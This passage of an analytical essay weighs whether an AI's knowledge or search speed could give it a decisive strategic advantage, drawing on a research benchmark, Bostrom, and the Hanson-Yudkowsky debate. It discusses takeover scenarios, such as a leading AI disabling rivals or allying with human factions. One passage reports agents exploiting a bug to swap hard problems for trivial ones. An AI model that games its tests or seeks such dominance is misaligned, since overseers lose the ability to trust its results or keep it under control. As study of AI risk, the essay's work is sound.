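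For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions with the same Coder. They had recently been at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and were paid to read about the field for 4–16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the model was compared with the best attempt. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

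Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 useful bits, or two years of falling compute prices. This is small compared with the savings in protein design, but the baseline here is the best of several experts rather than someone who knows nothing. The saving is also in time on the same machine, and adding a second processor wouldn't necessarily save as much, because each experiment builds on the last.

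Both sides relied mainly on known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known ideas, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component in some important way.

The models were worse than the experts at handling noise. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

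These tasks are also much easier to score than most research, since marking a submission usually takes under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, while Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score badly. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version.

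TasteVal doesn't measure how much either kind of researcher improves on blind search, because it didn't include one. Its "naive baseline" is a single weak submission that sets the zero point of the scale. A fair test would give an optimiser such as TPE the same Coder and the same 40 hours, but someone would first have to choose which settings it could change.

OpenAI's o1, an older model, usually found one submission that worked and then used the rest of its budget to vary the settings. The best experts needed only about 7% of its computing time to match its final score.

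## From faster search to a decisive advantage

On TasteVal's research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. An AI company would pay a lot for that efficiency, but it wouldn't let the company dictate terms to its competitors, let alone to governments. Finding solutions faster than everyone else isn't enough to make an AI unstoppable.

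### What counts as decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". Its holder could set up what he calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes the most important decisions, but might choose not to. That agency could be a tyranny, a democracy or an AI.

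The lead an AI would need for a decisive advantage depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every attack, including future ones. An AI that could wreck civilisation but would perish along with it has no decisive advantage in this sense, though it would still be dangerous.

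An AI could outperform all of humanity without having a decisive advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, imagines an AI whose copies together achieve more than everyone on Earth but work for many different owners. The copies have no common strategy, so they don't act as a single power. Grace thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

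A speed-up in search therefore gives its holder a decisive advantage only if it is large enough to matter outside the laboratory, applies to the tasks that settle the contest, and lasts long enough for the holder to do something irreversible before rivals can copy it.

### How large a lead, and for how long

Searching is only part of any project. Suppose a new weapon takes ten months, nine to find a design and one to build it. If search takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

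1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With *f* at 0.9 and *s* at 1,000, the factor is 9.9. It stays below 10 however fast the search becomes, because the building still takes a month.

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion dollars would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If its output was originally worth what it spent, it would then produce $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A project with a larger budget would need a smaller gain. One that already spends $100 billion would reach $10 trillion with a 100-fold gain.

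In theory, a little over 13 useful bits make a search 10,000 times faster. Making a whole organisation that much more productive is far harder, because so much of its work isn't search. But one reader objected that dominating the world doesn't require outproducing it, since a military lead might be enough and an AI could steal what other people make. Christiano replied that a firm that grew so rich would be more likely to have its own assets seized. Who is right depends on how well the AI can fight and defend itself, and a measured speed-up in research is poor evidence of that.

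History gives some idea of how long leads last. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The gaps between the first country and the second were roughly:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 |

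In many of these races, the country that was behind benefited from spying and published work. Leads once lasted much longer. For example, China kept its monopoly on silk for over two thousand years.

None of the six leads proved decisive, not even the four years in which only the United States had atomic bombs. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about why. One thought the Americans could have dominated the world if they had been ruthless enough to bomb Soviet cities at once and keep building bombs. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its factories. Nobody can settle that now, so it remains unclear whether even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence could have been enough to dominate the world.

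A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Three months later it reaches strong superintelligence, far beyond human ability. A rival follows six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the crossover, and Bostrom thinks the leader could use that time to permanently disable the rival. He compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front starts down the other side.

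The durations are invented, but the reasoning is sound. If ability grows tenfold a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about three times as capable as its nearest rival. If ability grows a thousandfold a year, the same lead makes it about 32 times as capable. Whether that is enough for a decisive advantage depends on what the leader can do in six months.

### Copying

Economists call software and knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom argues that if all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ mainly in compute and data. So the easier knowledge is to copy, the more the race depends on computation, as Sutton would expect. But copying takes time and effort, and Bostrom notes that the originator of an idea can enjoy a short monopoly even after publishing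 it.

Recorded human knowledge is especially easy to copy, because so much of it is public that any developer with enough money can train on much the same internet. An AI trained on all of it has a large advantage over evolution, or over an optimiser that starts with no knowledge, but hardly any over another AI trained on the same material. This is probably the weakest point in the claim that all human knowledge would make an AI unstoppable, because the rivals that could stop it would have much of that knowledge too.

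In 2014 Bostrom thought that reading might give an AI a sudden boost. He imagined a system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read enormously faster. Within a few weeks it would master the Library of Congress and know more than any human. Language models instead became capable largely by training on a vast amount of text, so they have already had most of that boost.

A developer's own discoveries, such as the results of its experiments and its training methods, are harder for others to get, but they still leak. A rival can pick up some of a model's skill by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek's small model learned more from imitating R1's solutions than an identical model did from practice. Someone who steals the trained network gets everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues count perfect copying, including of memories, among the great advantages of digital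 minds, but anyone who has the file can make those copies.

An AI might guard its secrets better than a company run by people. Bostrom suggests that its parts could be perfectly loyal, with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away. An experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe gives some reason to doubt this. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference, and one found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but several other agents then denounced the cheating without being asked, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Agents that report on one another could presumably also leak secrets.

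*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the usual conclusion that progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, which trade with and steal from one another. On that view, others will always be only slightly behind the leader and will form coalitions against it. This describes the Industrial Revolution fairly well, but it assumes that copying keeps pace with discovery. Bostrom points out that a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the riders in front. Similarly, a developer with outdated machines may be unable to use a breakthrough even after reading about it.

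Whether an early lead grows or fades is also an economic question. *Decisive Economic Advantage* discusses what kinds of feedback could make a lead compound, and treats DeepSeek's success as ambiguous evidence. It might mean that AI companies tend to catch up with one another, or only that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked.

### Knowledge and compute together

The case for a decisive edge rests on more than reading. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise speed in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it took a thousand switching operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine built from 2025 hardware could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person, getting through a year's thinking in 53 minutes. They stress that the thousand operations aren't an estimate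 of how many it would take to simulate a real neuron. They add that such a machine wouldn't need to sleep, could make copies of itself and could trade experiences with them.

An AI armed with all human knowledge doesn't have to choose between knowledge and compute. It can start from what people know, run a blind search where trials take few resources, learn from the results and pass the lessons on to every copy. The best tuning results of 2026 already came from a simple mixture of this kind, in which a language model corrected some of an evolutionary search's proposals. Sutton's history is no evidence against an AI that uses search and learning as he recommends and also draws on human knowledge.

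Yudkowsky and Soares expect small advantages to compound, and they cite the Spanish conquistadors. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with only a few hundred men of their own. But readers of Grace's post pointed out that the Spanish also took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which they were immune, and had many local rebels on their side. Kokotajlo, one of those readers, replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions. The precedent supports the idea that a small group can conquer a large one, but it is weaker support for the idea that better knowledge is enough, because so much else helped the Spanish.

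A well-read AI also has weaknesses that a rival could exploit. KataGo lost to a far weaker program that had practised against a copy of it. A big lead in general ability may therefore not protect an AI from an opponent that has specialised in beating it, at least if the opponent can practise against a copy.

Inherited ideas can also be a handicap if they steer the search away from the best answer. A rival with less knowledge but better feedback, such as a drug company that can run its own trials, might then find that answer first. And knowledge doesn't remove every obstacle. Well-encrypted messages, for example, should stay secret from an AI with all human knowledge unless it finds a flaw in the method or steals the key.

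### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing in 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they call "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where ability comes from. Hanson emphasised content, the huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools that many people and companies build up over time. If ability depends mainly on content, no single project is likely to outrun everyone else. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, the basic design of a mind, and gave the difference between humans and chimpanzees as an example. Yudkowsky recalls Hanson answering that this was a one-time gain from letting culture accumulate. Grace quotes Hanson, who had worked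 in AI for nine years, as saying he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He thought that what mattered in most big systems was "getting lots of detail right".

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, which outplayed its predecessors without learning from human games, as evidence for his side. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he argued that centuries of accumulated Go knowledge should have been a barrier to rapid progress, but that DeepMind had discarded it and got a better player. He repeated an old line of his, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He also pointed out that one laboratory with a simple design had pulled ahead of everyone, and that Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without the self-improvement he had expected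 to drive such jumps.

Yudkowsky foresaw the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone. He replied that humans had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn the game. He wanted opponents who believed that the real world contains facts an AI can't learn quickly to state that as an assumption, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or inverting matrices, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. People solve most real problems with complicated combinations of such tools. The dispute was about a system that could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy, and the success of one simple tool was little evidence about that.

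Yudkowsky's inference about content is right for Go but doesn't hold everywhere. DORA also learned without human games, but it did badly at Diplomacy because it didn't know how people play. Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody else could just go out and build AlphaGo Zero, because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. That was no longer true by 2019, when both Facebook and David Wu had built programs of the same kind, so DeepMind's large lead in Go lasted about two years.

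If our accumulated skills are worth so little, an AI gains little by acquiring them, which is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to win because it has all human knowledge. On Yudkowsky's argument, its advantage would have to come from learning and designing better than we do.

Hanson was right that one game is weak evidence about a whole economy. But he had also estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away, which now looks much too long. In the discussion of his reply, he agreed that it would be relevant evidence if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex. Since then, a single method, training a large network to predict text, has produced models that write software, prove theorems and plan experiments. This favours Yudkowsky, but Genewein and colleagues describe how developers have added more and more to that method, including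 long sequences of later training stages, memory systems and external tools. Some of those later stages now use at least as much compute as the original training. The models also needed trillions of words of human content, which makes them much closer to what Hanson had in mind than AlphaGo Zero was.

### Routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues take the question further than either man could in 2017. They set the bar for superintelligence high. It should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and need perhaps a tenth of the time. They see four ways to get there from human-level AI, which could all happen at once:

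- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding compute, data and larger models.
- **New methods.** Researchers find a fundamentally better kind of AI.
- **Groups.** Large numbers of human-level AIs divide up the work, as companies and research institutes do.
- **Recursive improvement.** AIs speed up AI research, which produces better AIs, and so on.

The routes differ in how easily a rival could follow. Anyone rich enough can buy more computers, so a lead from scaling or from running larger groups should last about as long as the difference in money and chips. A new method gives its inventor a head start until the method leaks. Recursive improvement is the most dangerous case, because a small lead could grow by itself, as in Bostrom's scenario. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody understands the dynamics of recursive improvement well, and that it might instead fizzle out quickly.

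They discuss seven possible obstacles. Developers may run out of good data, or out of money, chips and energy. Today's neural networks may prove insufficient. Governments may slow development by choice or under public pressure. The other three obstacles directly concern the value of knowledge.

Research gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. This may be a small problem if the researchers are AIs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same share of the world's computers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year, though the extra researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

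Genewein and colleagues also describe what they call the abstraction barrier. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on just as much text, but none of it containing any science from Newton's time or later. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models may also lack whatever concepts come next. If so, an AI with all human knowledge would be superb at recombining ideas but would have to get new ones from observation and experiment, which can go only as fast as physical processes allow. This is a thought experiment, and people did get from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity, so the barrier isn't absolute, though crossing it took them centuries of measurement as well as thought.

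The third is evaluation. An AI that improves itself needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements, and people can't easily provide one for abilities beyond their own. Groups of agents under pressure have already learned to exploit faults in their tests, as they did at the simulated conference, and a faster search only finds such faults sooner.

### Equal compute, unequal knowledge

Suppose two developers can each run 1,000 trials a day, and the first has ten more useful bits than the second. The first needs about 1,000 trials to find a solution, so it finishes in a day. The second needs about a million, which would take 1,000 days at that rate. If both developers' compute grows fourfold a year, the second needs only about 14 months, but by then the first has had more than a year to work on something else. The bitter lesson gives the less knowledgeable developer no advantage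 here, because cheaper compute helps both equally.

An AI without human knowledge can still beat one that has it if that knowledge rules out the best solutions, or if the first AI can learn what it lacks faster than the second advances. David Silver's company, which is trying to do without human data, is betting on something like this. The approach looks much more likely to work in games than in medicine.

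### Equal knowledge, unequal compute

A contest between developers with similar knowledge but different amounts of compute may be the most realistic one, since the leading developers have read the same books and hire from the same pool of people. The bitter lesson applies directly here, so the developer with more compute should do better. In chess, ten times the compute has historically added about 240 Elo points, which gives an expected score of 80%. That advantage is enough to make winning a hundred-game match a safe bet, but a single game is too uncertain for the same advantage to be a good reason to start a war.

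Rival developers' knowledge is also unlikely to stay equal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of at least three each year. A developer with two years of secret improvements could therefore match a rival with nine times its compute. Knowledge of how to build AI, rather than of chemistry or war, may be the kind that matters most in a race between AI developers.

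If research stays open, by contrast, Bostrom expects influence to follow existing wealth and power more closely, because money buys computers. An important exception, he thinks, is when hardware is plentiful and only a final insight is missing. A small group can then add that insight to what everyone has published and take the lead. In a completely closed race, the group would have to make all the earlier discoveries itself, which favours large organisations.

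### Cheap trials

When a computer can run and score each trial in a moment, a system that lacks knowledge can quickly make up for it through trial and error. AlphaGo Zero made up for its lack of human games in less than a day. Genewein and colleagues also expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a search that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Sutton's lesson is strongest where trials are this fast, and a lead that comes only from knowledge should be short there.

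A short lead can be enough when it matters who succeeds first. Computer security is the obvious example, because a program can quickly test whether an attack works. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let someone with access to a machine gain further control of it. The AI also drafted repairs. Defenders who find such flaws first can fix them, but an attacker with a week's lead could do a lot of damage before everyone else catches up. It is less clear that the damage would give the attacker control of anything, since people can disconnect machines and restore them from backups.

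### Costly trials

Knowledge stays valuable longest when each trial takes months. If each trial builds on the one before, a rival that needs 100 times as many trials can't catch up by running them in parallel, and more compute helps only if an accurate simulation can replace the trials. The bitter lesson provides very little reason to expect the rival to catch up, because it is based on the history of fields where computers could run the trials.

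But the leader also has to wait for physical processes. Genewein and colleagues list real time and the manipulation of matter among the limits on any superintelligence, because biological experiments and factory construction take time. During a year of construction, rivals can notice the project, spy on it and form alliances. The longer the project takes, the more likely it is that someone will steal the result or interfere before the lead becomes permanent.

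A project's success can also reveal useful information to its rivals. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that an invention works can encourage others to develop it independently. After the first atomic explosion, every government knew that a bomb was possible. If a rival has been dividing its money among five approaches and learns which one worked, it can drop the other four.
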